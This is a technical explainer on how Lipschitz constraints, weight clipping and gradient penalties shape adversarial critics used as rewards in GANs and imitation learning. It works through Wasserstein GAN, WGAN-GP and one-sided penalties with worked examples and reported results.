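# Lipschitz constraints, gradient penalties and information bottlenecks on adversarial critics

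## Why an unconstrained critic gives a poor reward

Adversarial learning trains a neural network without a hand-written measure of good output. A second network, the critic, learns to tell real examples from imitations. The first network, the learner, produces the imitations and adjusts itself to raise the critic's score, which serves as its reward. Researchers have used this method to train image generators, as well as simulated robots and animated characters that copy recorded movements.

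A critic can be very good at distinguishing real examples from the learner's output and still give a poor reward. Its score may be flat across the region where the learner's outputs lie, so that no small change to an output increases the reward. The score may also be high for inputs unlike any real example, and a learner trained to increase the score can end up producing them. Most techniques meant to prevent these problems limit how steeply the critic's score can change as its input changes, by clipping the critic's weights, penalising its gradient or rescaling its layers. Another technique limits how much information about the input the critic can use to compute its score.

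### The game, with a generator and with a policy

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the game and compared it to counterfeiters working against the police. Their learner is a generator, a network that turns random noise z into a sample G(z), for instance an image. Their critic, which they and most later papers call a discriminator, outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1: its estimate of the probability that x is real. The critic's weights move so as to increase

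(average of log D(x) over real samples) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples),

and the generator's weights move so as to decrease it. Each logarithm is the log-probability that the critic gives to the correct label, so the critic is an ordinary two-class classifier, except that one of its classes keeps changing. In practice the two networks take turns. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the critic one update for each update of the generator, because training it to completion every time would cost too much and, on a finite dataset, would overfit.

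In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) use a policy as the generator. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state of an environment. It learns from recorded state-action pairs from an expert, but it gets no reward from the environment and cannot ask the expert for more data. The critic compares the expert's pairs with the policy's own, and the policy improves by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the critic's score. On a simulated humanoid, the method matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data tested, while supervised copying of the expert's actions never got past 60 per cent of the expert's performance.

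Papers differ on whether a high D means "policy" or "expert". Ho and Ermon used a high D for the policy and had the policy minimise log D. With the labels swapped, the policy maximises −log(1 − D), the reward that Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) use in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*. The original GAN generator (2014) minimises log(1 − D), which is equivalent, so the same formula covers both policies and generators.

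### The best critic and its vanishing gradient

Suppose the learner stands still while the critic trains for as long as it needs. Write p(x) for the density of the real data at x and q(x) for the density of the learner's output. At each x the best critic chooses D to maximise p log D + q log(1 − D). The derivative of this with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

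D is one half where real and imitated samples are equally common. The formula uses only the two densities at x, not the distance from x to the real data. If the learner's samples and the real ones occupy separate regions, D is 1 throughout the real region. Throughout the learner's region p is zero, so D is 0 for a near-perfect imitation as well as a hopeless one.

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that a critic can separate real from generated samples perfectly while its input gradient, the derivative of its score with respect to its input rather than its weights, is exactly zero at every sample. Suppose the real and generated samples lie in two closed, bounded regions that do not touch, and let δ be the smallest distance between them. A critic D can equal 1 everywhere within δ/3 of the real region, equal 0 everywhere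 within δ/3 of the generated region, and change smoothly from 1 to 0 in the gap. D is then constant around every real and generated sample, so its input gradient there is zero.

A perfect critic can exist even when the regions of real and generated images meet. A generator that takes, for example, 100 random numbers as input can reach only a surface of at most 100 dimensions inside a space with thousands of pixel values. Real images seem to lie on low-dimensional surfaces too. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that two such surfaces meet at most in a negligible set, unless they line up in a way that any small random shift would destroy, so a perfect critic with zero gradient almost everywhere still exists. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) attributes the problem more directly to finite data. Training uses finite lists of real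 and generated points, and a flexible enough function can separate any two such lists that share no point.

Training may not find the flat, perfect critic, but Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a critic close to it is nearly as bad. If the two differ by less than ε, counting value and slope together, the gradient that reaches the generator's weights is smaller than M·ε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. They also trained a convolutional image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes over its data, froze it, and trained a fresh critic against it. The critic's accuracy reached 1, in some runs within 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked good. After 4,000 critic updates, the gradient reaching the generator had fallen "in the best case 5 orders of magnitude". Because further training made the critic a worse guide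 for the generator, practitioners have to guess how much critic training is enough.

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that log(1 − D) goes flat early in training, when the critic rejects the generator's samples with confidence. They had the generator maximise log D instead, which has the same fixed point and a much stronger gradient early on. But Arjovsky and Bottou found that when the critic's errors are modelled as random noise, the generator's updates under this loss have infinite variance. They admit that one assumption behind this result, that errors in the critic's value and in its slope are independent, is too strong. In their experiments with frozen generators, though, the gradients grew quickly and became noisier as the critic trained, and the resulting updates made the images worse.

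Changing the loss can't fully solve the problem, because the loss affects only part of the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient at a sample is the input gradient of the critic's raw score, which sets the direction, multiplied by a number that depends on the loss. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes vanishing gradients, whose size goes to zero, from uninformative ones, whose direction is unrelated to where the real data are. An unrestricted critic's gradients are usually uninformative, because at a generated sample with no real samples around it, the best critic reflects only local densities. A squared-error loss fixes the gradient's size but not its direction. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the training objective also penalises the critic's steepest slope, the best critic's gradient at a generated sample points towards some real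 sample whenever it is not zero.

### A worked example in one dimension

The critic's raw score before it becomes a probability is its logit, f(x), with D = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). It follows that 1 − D = 1/(1 + e^f), and so

−log(1 − D) = log(1 + e^f).

The function on the right is called softplus. It is close to zero when f is very negative and close to f when f is large. Its slope with respect to f is exactly D, so the slope of the reward at x is D(x) times the slope of the logit.

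Suppose two critics score points on a line, with the real data at 0 and the learner at 1. The steep critic has logit 10 − 20x, and the gentle one has logit 0.5 − x. Both rank the real data above the learner, and both logits cross zero halfway between them. The size of the reward's slope at several positions is as follows.

| Position x | Steep critic, 10 − 20x | Gentle critic, 0.5 − x |
|---|---|---|
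| 1.0 (learner) | 0.0009 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.0067 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.0 (real data) | 20 | 0.62 |

The steep critic's reward rises by 10 from the learner to the data, while the gentle critic's rises by only 0.5. But at the learner's position, the slope of the steep critic's reward is about 400 times smaller. Its logit changes by 20 per unit there, as it does everywhere, but the reward's slope is that figure multiplied by D, which is only about 0.000045. Larger steps don't fix this, because the slope at the data is some 22,000 times the slope at the learner, so a step size large enough for the learner's position would be far too large near the data.

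The best logit is log p(x) − log q(x). If the real data and the learner's output form two bell curves of equal spread σ, centred on 0 and 1, it equals (0.5 − x)/σ². The gentle critic is therefore optimal when the spread is 1, and the steep one when it is about 0.22. As the curves narrow, the best logit steepens without limit, although the learner's output stays the same distance from the real data. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) notes from the same formula that, in general, the input gradient of the best logit "can be unbounded or even incomputable", and gives this as the reason for restricting the critic.

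Networks trained on such data behave as the arithmetic predicts. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) trained an ordinary critic and a constrained one to separate two Gaussian distributions. The ordinary critic's output was flat over the learner's samples, while the constrained critic's output was nearly a straight line. Peng and colleagues ran a similar test with a different constraint and found that tightening the constraint softened a sharp boundary.

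### What a slope limit guarantees about peaks

The steepness in this example has a standard measure. A function r is K-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ K × ‖x − y‖,

and the smallest K that works is its Lipschitz constant: the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. For a differentiable function on an unbroken space such as the line, it is also the largest size that the input gradient takes anywhere. The gentle logit has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the steep one of 20.

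The definition yields a bound on what the learner can gain by leaving the data. Regard the learner's reward as a surface over the critic's input space, and let y be a real data point. If the reward is K-Lipschitz, then at any other input x

r(x) ≤ r(y) + K × ‖x − y‖.

The bound holds for every data point, so the tightest bound comes from the data point that makes the right-hand side smallest. With K = 1, an input at distance 0.1 from a data point can have a reward at most 0.1 higher than that point's, so the reward cannot have a narrow spike just beside the data.

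However, the bound loosens with distance, so it still allows spurious peaks, which are regions that the critic scores highly although their inputs are unlike the real data. A K-Lipschitz reward can exceed the reward at the data by any amount h at points at least h/K away. The constraint therefore limits how sharp a peak is, but does not stop a broad one from rising far from the data. The gentle critic is an example. Its logit keeps growing to the left of the data, and its reward is 10.5 at x = −10, compared with 0.97 at the data. A learner that follows its slope from x = 1 moves towards the real data and then past them.

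In high dimensions, small changes to each coordinate can add up to a large distance. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. If each one changes by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image moves a distance of about 11, and a 1-Lipschitz reward may rise by about 11.

The critic's training does not rule out such peaks. Its loss averages only over real samples and the learner's samples, and Goodfellow and colleagues remark in their proof that the critic need not be defined elsewhere. Its output elsewhere depends on how the network extrapolates. The game can correct these peaks because the learner's samples enter the critic's next round of training. Once the learner in the example has overshot to −1, the best gentle logit becomes x + 0.5, which slopes the other way and pushes the learner back. This correction comes only after the learner has reached the bad region, and only while the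 critic is still training, so a critic that is frozen and reused as a fixed reward keeps its peaks.

A reward peak can also do harm when it is in the right place. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) focuses mainly on spikes that form on the expert's own data when the critic memorises it. These spikes correctly mark where the expert was, but a reward made of isolated spikes is hard for the policy to optimise. A limit on the critic's slope addresses this directly by forcing each spike to fall off gradually.

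The bound also requires the slope limit to hold along the whole line between x and the data point. Zhou and colleagues show how a weaker condition can fail. In their example, the real data fill one vertical line in the plane and the generated data fill a parallel line at distance 1. The only constraint is that a real point's score can exceed a generated point's score by at most the distance between them. A critic that outputs 1 on the real data and 0 on the generated data is optimal under this constraint, but its values between the lines are unconstrained, so the generated points may receive no usable gradient.

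### Limiting the logit or limiting the probability

The slope of the reward is D times the slope of the logit, and D is at most 1, so a K-Lipschitz logit gives a K-Lipschitz reward. The bound on peaks then applies with the same K.

Limiting the slope of the probability D does not limit the slope of the reward, −log(1 − D). The reward's slope is the slope of D divided by 1 − D, and 1 − D approaches zero as the critic becomes sure that an input is real. For example, suppose the real data is at 0 and D = 1 − x for x between 0 and 1. The slope of D has size 1 throughout, but the reward is −log x, whose slope has size 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. The reward itself also grows without bound as x approaches the data.

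Measuring the slope of D can also hide the problem. For the steep critic, D has a slope of about 0.0009 at the learner and, by symmetry, at the real data, so D would appear nearly flat if checked only at those two places, even though the reward's slope at the data is 20. Only a check somewhere between the two, where the slope of D reaches 5, would show how steep it is.

The distinction matters in practice because papers do not all constrain the same quantity. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* applies its gradient penalty to D, after the squashing, and uses −log(1 − D) as the reward. A tiny constant inside the logarithm keeps the reward finite, but the resulting bound on the reward's slope is too loose to be useful. The slope stays moderate in such a system because D stays well below 1. For example, if D never exceeds 0.9, the reward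 is at most ten times as steep as D.

### Three ways a learner reads the critic

How much a flat or jagged critic harms a learner depends on what information the learner uses from it. A generator uses the critic's gradient with respect to the image. The critic is a differentiable function of the image, and the image is a differentiable function of the generator's weights, so the chain rule converts this gradient into a gradient with respect to the weights. The problems of vanishing and uninformative gradients described above therefore apply fully to the generator.

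A policy usually cannot be trained by following the critic's input gradient, because its actions pass through an environment whose equations are unknown. Ho and Ermon's method uses the critic's score only as a number. Training adds up the scores that follow each action and makes actions with better totals more likely. The update averages ∇ log π(a|s) × Q(s, a), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and Q(s, a) is the sum of rewards expected afterwards. This requires the gradient of the policy's own log-probabilities, but not the critic's input gradient. Such methods are on-policy, meaning that they learn only from what the current policy has just done. Peng and colleagues also train their animated characters this way.

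Flatness still hurts an on-policy learner, but in a different way. If its actions land between 0.9 and 1.1 in the one-dimensional example, the steep critic's rewards at the two ends differ by about 0.0003 and the gentle critic's by about 0.08. The steep critic therefore rewards the better action almost the same as the worse one, and random variation in the rest of the episode can easily hide the difference. Rescaling the rewards can enlarge the gap, but it also enlarges the noise. However, this learner compares rewards over the whole range of actions it tries, so it can learn from a cliff in the reward within that range, even where the slope at any single point would mislead.

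Off-policy actor-critic methods use the critic in a third way. They reuse stored experience from earlier policies, which greatly reduces the interaction they need with the environment, and they train an additional network, the value function, to predict the discounted sum of future rewards from a state and action. (In reinforcement learning, "critic" usually means this value network, but here it still means the adversarial critic.) The policy then follows the gradient of the value function with respect to the action. The adversarial critic supplies only reward values, as it does for an on-policy learner, but a sharp peak in those rewards can reappear in the value function, whose gradient updates the policy.

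Since the learned reward is differentiable in the action, an off-policy learner could also follow its gradient directly, as a generator does. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* calls this gradient myopic because it improves the reward of the present step and ignores all later ones. Its experiments added the reward gradient to the value function's gradient whenever the two pointed in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between them was nearly always slightly negative, so the reward gradient was almost never added and performance did not change.

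## Weight clipping in the first Wasserstein GAN

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced weight clipping when they changed the GAN's training objective. They wanted a measure of the gap between real and generated data that shrinks steadily as the two approach each other. They chose the Wasserstein-1 distance, which a critic can compute only if its slope is bounded.

### The distance and its dual

If each distribution is a pile of earth, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the least work, in mass times distance, that turns one pile into the other. A transport plan pairs real points x with generated points y, so that the x's follow the real distribution P and the y's follow the learner's distribution Q. Then

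W(P, Q) = the minimum, over all transport plans, of the average of ‖x − y‖.

Suppose the real data fill a vertical line in the plane and the generated data fill a parallel line at distance θ. All the mass has to move a distance θ, so the Wasserstein distance W equals θ. With the best critic, the original GAN game instead minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is log 2 (about 0.69) for every θ except 0, where it is 0. A generator that can move its line sideways therefore gets a slope of 1 from W but no slope from the divergence. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for any feedforward generator, W is continuous in the generator's weights and differentiable almost everywhere.

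Searching through transport plans is hopeless for images, but a classical theorem, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, gives the same number in another form:

W(P, Q) = the maximum, over all 1-Lipschitz functions f, of (average of f over real samples) − (average of f over generated samples).

One direction of the theorem is easy to check. Under any transport plan, the difference between the two averages equals the average of f(x) − f(y), which is at most the average of ‖x − y‖ when f is 1-Lipschitz. The difference therefore can't exceed the smallest average distance over all plans, and by the theorem the best f reaches this bound. The function f is a critic whose output isn't squashed into a probability, and the learner's reward is f itself.

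*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives a minimal example. All the real mass sits at 0 and all the generated mass at some t > 0. The critic f(x) = −x scores them 0 and −t, and the difference, t, is exactly the Wasserstein distance between them. The critic −Kx gives a difference of K × t, so without a slope limit the critic could raise its objective indefinitely by getting steeper. The original GAN's classification objective, by contrast, can never rise above zero, however steep the critic becomes.

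The constraint also stops the best critic from steepening without limit as bell curves narrow, as the best logit does. For two curves of equal spread centred on 0 and 1, the best 1-Lipschitz critic is −x at any width, because one curve is the other moved by 1. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the best critic's input gradients, passed back through the generator, give the exact gradient of W. They conclude that one can and should train the critic to completion, which would ruin the generator's gradient with the original loss.

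However, Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017) point out in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* that even a perfect Wasserstein critic may not rank every real point above every generated one. Suppose two real points sit at 0 and one at 2, while one generated point sits at 1 and two at 3. The optimal transport plan moves mass rightwards, so the best critic's score falls by 1 per unit from 0 to 3. It scores the generated point at 1 as −1 and the real point at 2 as −2. A learner that collected its samples at 1 would therefore outscore some of the real data. Petzka and colleagues expect later critic updates to flatten such a peak and report no major trouble from it in practice, but those updates don't happen if someone freezes the critic and reuses it.

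### The algorithm

The theorem needs a maximum over all 1-Lipschitz functions, and there is no direct way to search that set with a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues approximated the maximum by keeping every critic weight inside a fixed box. Every function the network can then represent is K-Lipschitz for some K that depends only on the box and the architecture. Replacing 1 by K in the dual multiplies the maximum by K, which they treated as an irrelevant scaling factor.

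Each round starts with five critic updates. For each update the algorithm

1. draws 64 real images and generates 64 more from random noise;
2. moves the critic's weights so as to increase the average real score minus the average generated score, at a learning rate of 0.00005;
3. cuts every weight back to the interval from −0.01 to 0.01, so that a weight of 0.013 becomes 0.01.

The generator then takes one step to raise the critic's average score on 64 fresh samples. The optimiser is RMSProp, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Adam, the more common choice, sometimes made training unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that its momentum was the cause, because the critic's loss keeps changing.

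"Wasserstein GAN" reports tests of weight clipping on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of bedrooms, using three generators: a standard convolutional network, the same network without batch normalisation (which standardises activations across a batch), and a fully connected network. The original GAN failed without batch normalisation and produced many near-identical images with the fully connected network. The clipped critic successfully trained all three generators. Its estimate of the Wasserstein distance fell as the images improved, so researchers could for the first time follow a GAN's progress from its loss.

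*Wasserstein GAN* reports no mode collapse, the failure in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output, and argues that a fully trained critic makes it impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the Wasserstein objective does not remove mode collapse or guarantee that a neural critic has found the best function. The objective also does not guarantee that the alternating updates converge, a problem better discussed with the R1 penalty.

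It is also doubtful that the method works because it estimates W well. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) compared a critic under a gradient penalty with a method that computes the distance between batches very accurately. The penalised critic estimated the distance badly but gave realistic faces, while the accurate method gave blurry ones. The slope limit was introduced to estimate W, but it seems to help for some other reason. Zhou and colleagues proved that penalising the steepest slope points the critic's gradients towards real samples, which is a better candidate explanation.

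Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to impose the Lipschitz constraint. A large clip value makes the critic slow to train to completion because the weights take a long time to reach their limits, and a small one can make gradients vanish in a network with many layers. They tried variants, such as projecting the weights onto a sphere, but found little difference and kept clipping because it was simple and already worked well.

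### How little the clip value says about the slope

A layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix. The matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. If the activation functions between layers have slopes of at most 1, as ReLU does (it passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero), the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

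If every entry of an m by n matrix is at most c in absolute value, the matrix's norm is at most √(mn) × c. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) states this bound and calls it coarse. For a 512 by 512 layer with c = 0.01, the bound is 512 × 0.01 = 5.12, and a matrix with 0.01 in every position reaches it.

If every entry stays at the limit but its sign is chosen by coin toss, the layer's largest singular value is about 2 × √512 × 0.01, or 0.45. This estimate uses a result in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (Vershynin, 2010), which gives the largest singular value of a large N by n random matrix with independent entries of unit variance as about √N + √n.

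Over four such layers, the products are 5.12⁴, about 690, and 0.45⁴, about 0.04, a ratio of more than 16,000. The first network can reach a slope of about 690 because positive inputs pass through every ReLU unchanged. The second figure is only an upper bound, and the true slope is probably lower.

This weakens the case for treating K as an irrelevant factor. The guarantee against narrow peaks only limits the reward's rise to K per unit of distance from the data, so with K = 690 it rules out little. If the actual slope is 0.04 or less, there are no sharp peaks, but the learner may get almost no signal.

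The gap also distorts what the critic learns, because the critic's objective grows in proportion to its slope. Suppose one setting of the weights gives exactly the right function at a slope of 0.04. Its objective is 0.04 × W, where W is the Wasserstein distance. A crude function that captures only 1 per cent of that distance, but at a slope of 690, has an objective of 6.9 × W, so training will favour it.

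Petzka and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with clip value c attains the largest slope that clipping allows only if each column of the first weight matrix is constant, at c or −c, and every later weight equals c. All the units in a layer then compute the same number, so the critic's output depends only on a sum of the image's pixel values with fixed signs. The best critic under a slope limit always reaches that limit somewhere, so if the limit is the largest slope the network can attain, a clipped network can almost never represent the best critic.

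### Simple critics and unstable gradients

In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani and colleagues (2017) found the same thing in trained critics. For several toy distributions, they fixed the generator's output at the real data plus unit-variance Gaussian noise instead of training a generator. They trained critics to completion and plotted the scores as a surface. The clipped critics ignored the higher moments of the data, meaning features of its shape beyond its average position and spread, and learned very simple approximations to the best function. In a critic trained on the Swiss roll, a spiral of points, the weights were concentrated at the two ends of the clipping range.

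In a second experiment on the Swiss roll, both networks had 12 layers, with ReLU activations and no batch normalisation. Gulrajani and colleagues tried clip values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and measured the gradient of the critic's loss at each layer. With each value, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially as it passed back through the network.

A rough calculation shows why the clip value c is so hard to choose. Suppose each layer is 512 units wide and every weight is either c or −c, with random sign. Each weight matrix then multiplies the length of a typical gradient by about c × √512, and a ReLU that blocks half the units divides it by a further √2, which gives a factor of about 16c per layer. Over ten layers, a clip value of 0.1 enlarges the gradient about 110 times, 0.01 shrinks it to about a hundred-millionth of its size, and 0.001 shrinks it to about 10⁻¹⁸. The change stays within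 a factor of ten only if c is between about 0.05 and 0.08, and a different width would shift that range. Trained weights don't have random signs, so these numbers only roughly indicate how sensitive the gradient is to c.

Gulrajani and colleagues did not claim that these failures always occur. Batch normalisation reduces them, and Arjovsky and colleagues had used it in all their experiments. Even with it, very deep clipped critics often failed to converge. Other limits on the weights, including weight decay and a cap on their overall norm, caused similar problems. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still describes clipping as requiring little computation but prone to exploding or vanishing gradients and a loss of capacity.

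Miyato and colleagues explain the loss of capacity through the singular values. The squares of a matrix's singular values have the same sum as the squares of its entries, so clipping the entries limits that sum. For the 512 by 512 layer the limit is 5.12², or about 26. A layer that reaches it with a single nonzero singular value stretches one feature of the input by a factor of 5.12 and discards the rest, while one with 512 equal singular values keeps every feature but stretches each by only 0.23. A critic that benefits from being steep therefore tends towards matrices of low rank, which pass on few features. In image critics with a clip value of 0.01, Miyato and colleagues found that a few singular values dominated in the first five layers. They consider low rank especially harmful in the early layers, whose outputs have passed through only a few ReLU steps and still lie in a mostly linear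 space. Dropping many features there can leave the critic oversimplified.

### The effect on the reward surface

Clipping does work better than no constraint. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues used a single loss, built on classification error, and varied only the constraint on the critic. They scored the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images; lower is better. Without a constraint, training diverged, with an FID of about 380. Clipping lowered the FID to 96.4, but a gradient penalty lowered it to 43.7. The gap between the two methods evidently depends on the rest of the system, since Miyato and colleagues found a much smaller one on the same dataset with other losses and longer training: 42.6 for clipping and 40.2 for the gradient penalty.

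Weight clipping is an unreliable way to keep the reward smooth enough to follow. It prevents the critic from becoming infinitely steep and, with the Wasserstein objective, avoids the saturation that flattens an ordinary critic's reward. But the critic's slope still depends on its width, its depth and the signs of its weights, and practitioners have to find a workable clip value by trial and error.

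Clipping suppresses sharp peaks mostly by leaving the critic too simple to form them, but a critic this simple also misses real differences between inputs. If the first layer discards a feature, the score stays constant however far an input moves from the data along that direction. The critic that only adds up signed pixels gives a real photograph the same score as any meaningless pattern with the same total. A learner that uses such a score as its reward cannot exploit a narrow peak, but it can move through a flat region of bad inputs that score as well as real ones.

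Simplicity doesn't reliably prevent memorisation either. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained large clipped critics on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the training loss diverged from the loss on held-out images because the critics had begun to overfit. They replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's input gradient and kept the Wasserstein objective.

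## The gradient penalty of WGAN-GP

Gulrajani and colleagues named their method WGAN-GP, where GP stands for gradient penalty. Clipping controls the critic's slope only indirectly, through the weights. WGAN-GP measures the slope at sample points, as the length of the input gradient, and adds a term to the critic's loss that grows as this length moves away from 1 in either direction. The target of 1 comes from a property of the best Wasserstein critic.

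### Why the target slope is 1

An optimal transport plan matches each generated point x with one or more real points y. From x to y, a 1-Lipschitz critic f can rise by at most the distance between them. By the duality theorem, the best critic's average rise equals the average distance over matched pairs. No pair can rise by more than its own distance, so practically every matched pair must reach it exactly:

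f(y) − f(x) = ‖y − x‖.

On the straight line from x to y, the critic's score can rise by at most 1 per unit of distance, but its total rise must equal the full distance. It must therefore rise at a rate of exactly 1 all the way, because a flatter stretch would require another stretch steeper than 1. Wherever the critic is differentiable on the line, its input gradient has a component of 1 along the line. Since the gradient's length is at most 1, its sideways component must be zero, so the gradient has length 1 and points straight at y, the matched real point.

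This reward surface is nearly ideal for training a generator. Each sample gets a gradient towards the real point that the transport plan assigns to it, and the gradient is equally strong however far away that point is.

### The loss and its cost

The critic's weights move so as to decrease

(average of f over generated samples) − (average of f over real samples) + λ × (average of (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²).

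The first two terms are the Wasserstein objective with its sign reversed. The third is the one-centred gradient penalty. Ideally the points x̂ would lie on lines between matched pairs, but finding the matching is the hard problem that the critic is there to avoid. Gulrajani and colleagues used random pairs. For each x̂, the algorithm draws a real image x, a generated image G(z) and a random number ε between 0 and 1, and blends the two images:

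x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)G(z).

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" uses a weight λ of 10 in all its experiments, from two-dimensional toy problems to large image networks. With this weight, a slope of 1.1 at every sampled point adds 0.1 to the loss, and a slope of 2 adds 10. As with clipping, the critic gets five updates for each generator update.

The critic cannot use batch normalisation, because it would make the score of one image depend on the other images in the batch. The penalty treats the score as a function of one image and limits its gradient with respect to that image alone. Gulrajani and colleagues recommend layer normalisation instead, which standardises activations within a single example.

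The penalty takes more computation than an ordinary loss. The program runs the critic forwards and then backwards to get the gradient with respect to the image. This gradient depends on the critic's weights, so the program must then differentiate through the backward pass to find how each weight affects the gradient's length. Gulrajani and colleagues do not report this extra computation separately. On CIFAR-10, their method converged more slowly in wall-clock time than DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, though the extra critic updates probably account for part of the difference.

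Differentiating twice also brings in the second derivatives of the activation functions. ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, but critics that used it still trained well. Networks with ELU, whose slope is continuous but has a kink, failed to train until Gulrajani and colleagues replaced ELU with a very similar smooth function.

### Reliability across architectures

Most of the experiments use the Inception score, which relies on Inception, an image classifier that had learned 1,000 kinds of object from the ImageNet photographs. The classifier assigns each generated image a probability for every label. Averaging these probabilities over all generated images gives the overall label frequencies. The score is

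exp(average over images of KL(label probabilities for the image ‖ overall label frequencies)),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image but gives different images different labels. A generator that always produces the same image scores 1, and one whose images fall with certainty into ten equally common classes scores 10. The formula involves no real images, so a generator can score well without matching the data. In *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets*, Zhou and colleagues also found the score very unstable during training and between starting points, while FID was fairly stable.

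Gulrajani and colleagues sampled 200 architectures at random, varying the activation function (four options), the depth (4 to 20 layers), the width (three options) and whether the networks used normalisation. They trained each on ImageNet images downsampled to 32 by 32 pixels, once with the standard GAN loss and once with WGAN-GP, and counted a run as a success if its Inception score exceeded a threshold.

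| Minimum score | Successes with WGAN-GP | Successes with the standard GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 192 |
| 3.0 | 198 | 111 |
| 5.0 | 189 | 42 |
| 7.0 | 109 | 6 |
| 9.0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5.0, 147 architectures succeeded only with WGAN-GP, 42 succeeded with both methods, and none succeeded only with the standard GAN. The gap was still wide at 7.0, just below the 7.24 that Gulrajani and colleagues' ordinary DCGAN reached. This is strong evidence that the penalty makes training less sensitive to the choice of network. It is weaker evidence about the best images each method can produce, because they ran each method with one fixed group of settings and chose the architectures to show where WGAN-GP succeeds. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* cites a large comparison of seven GAN losses, each with 100 random groups of settings, in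 which the standard GAN came very close to WGAN-GP once it had good settings.

The comparison with clipping on CIFAR-10 was better controlled, because both methods used the same optimiser and learning rate. WGAN-GP improved faster and reached a better Inception score. Switching to the Adam optimiser with a higher learning rate improved WGAN-GP further, to about the level of DCGAN. A larger residual network scored 7.86, the best published result at the time for a generator trained without labels. On photographs of bedrooms, only WGAN-GP successfully trained every architecture that Gulrajani and colleagues tried, including 101-layer networks, with the same settings.

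A test on text shows the slope limit's effect more directly. Real text is encoded as a sequence of vectors, each with a 1 for the character present and 0 for all others, while the generator outputs mixtures such as 0.7 of one letter and 0.3 of another. An unconstrained critic can reject every mixture outright, which gives the generator no direction for improvement. With a Lipschitz critic, the score has to rise gradually from the mixtures to the real characters. With WGAN-GP, the generator learned to produce 32-character strings that were badly misspelt but recognisably English, and Gulrajani and colleagues could not get comparable results from the standard loss.

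### Random pairs and slopes below 1

The theory guarantees that the best critic has a slope of 1 between matched points, but the algorithm penalizes departures from that slope between randomly paired points. Petzka and colleagues consider this harmful. Suppose the real data sit at 0 and the generated points at −1 and 1. The best critic is the tent-shaped function 1 − |x|. Any smooth approximation to it must flatten at the top, where the penalty then applies because the slope falls below 1. Petzka and colleagues prove that the best critic keeps this shape when bell curves replace the points, so the problem isn't confined to isolated samples.

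The target of 1 also causes trouble once the generator matches the data. The critic then has no difference to detect and could be constant, but a constant critic incurs the full penalty of 10. The loss is lowest for a critic that keeps a slope of 1 in some arbitrary direction, which pushes the generator away from the data distribution. This problem is related to WGAN-GP's failure to converge on the Dirac-GAN, a one-parameter toy game discussed with the R1 penalty.

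Petzka and colleagues proposed penalizing only gradient norms above 1, and replaced the squared term with max(0, ‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)². On the Swiss roll, the two-sided penalty with a weight of 10 produced neither a good critic nor a good generator, while the one-sided penalty worked with the same weight and much larger ones. They then trained both versions on CIFAR-10 with the network and settings of Gulrajani and colleagues, and recorded the best Inception score for each.

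| Penalty weight λ | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.78 | 8.02 |
| 5 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 7.84 | 7.99 |
| 100 | 7.55 | 7.82 |
| 200 | 7.47 | 7.72 |

The one-sided version is ahead in every row, but the gaps are small given how unstable the score is. Gulrajani and colleagues had compared the two penalties on 174 random architectures and reported that the two-sided penalty won 100 times and the one-sided 77 times. Those counts add up to 177 rather than 174, and the difference was not statistically significant. They thought the one-sided penalty would probably do better in some settings.

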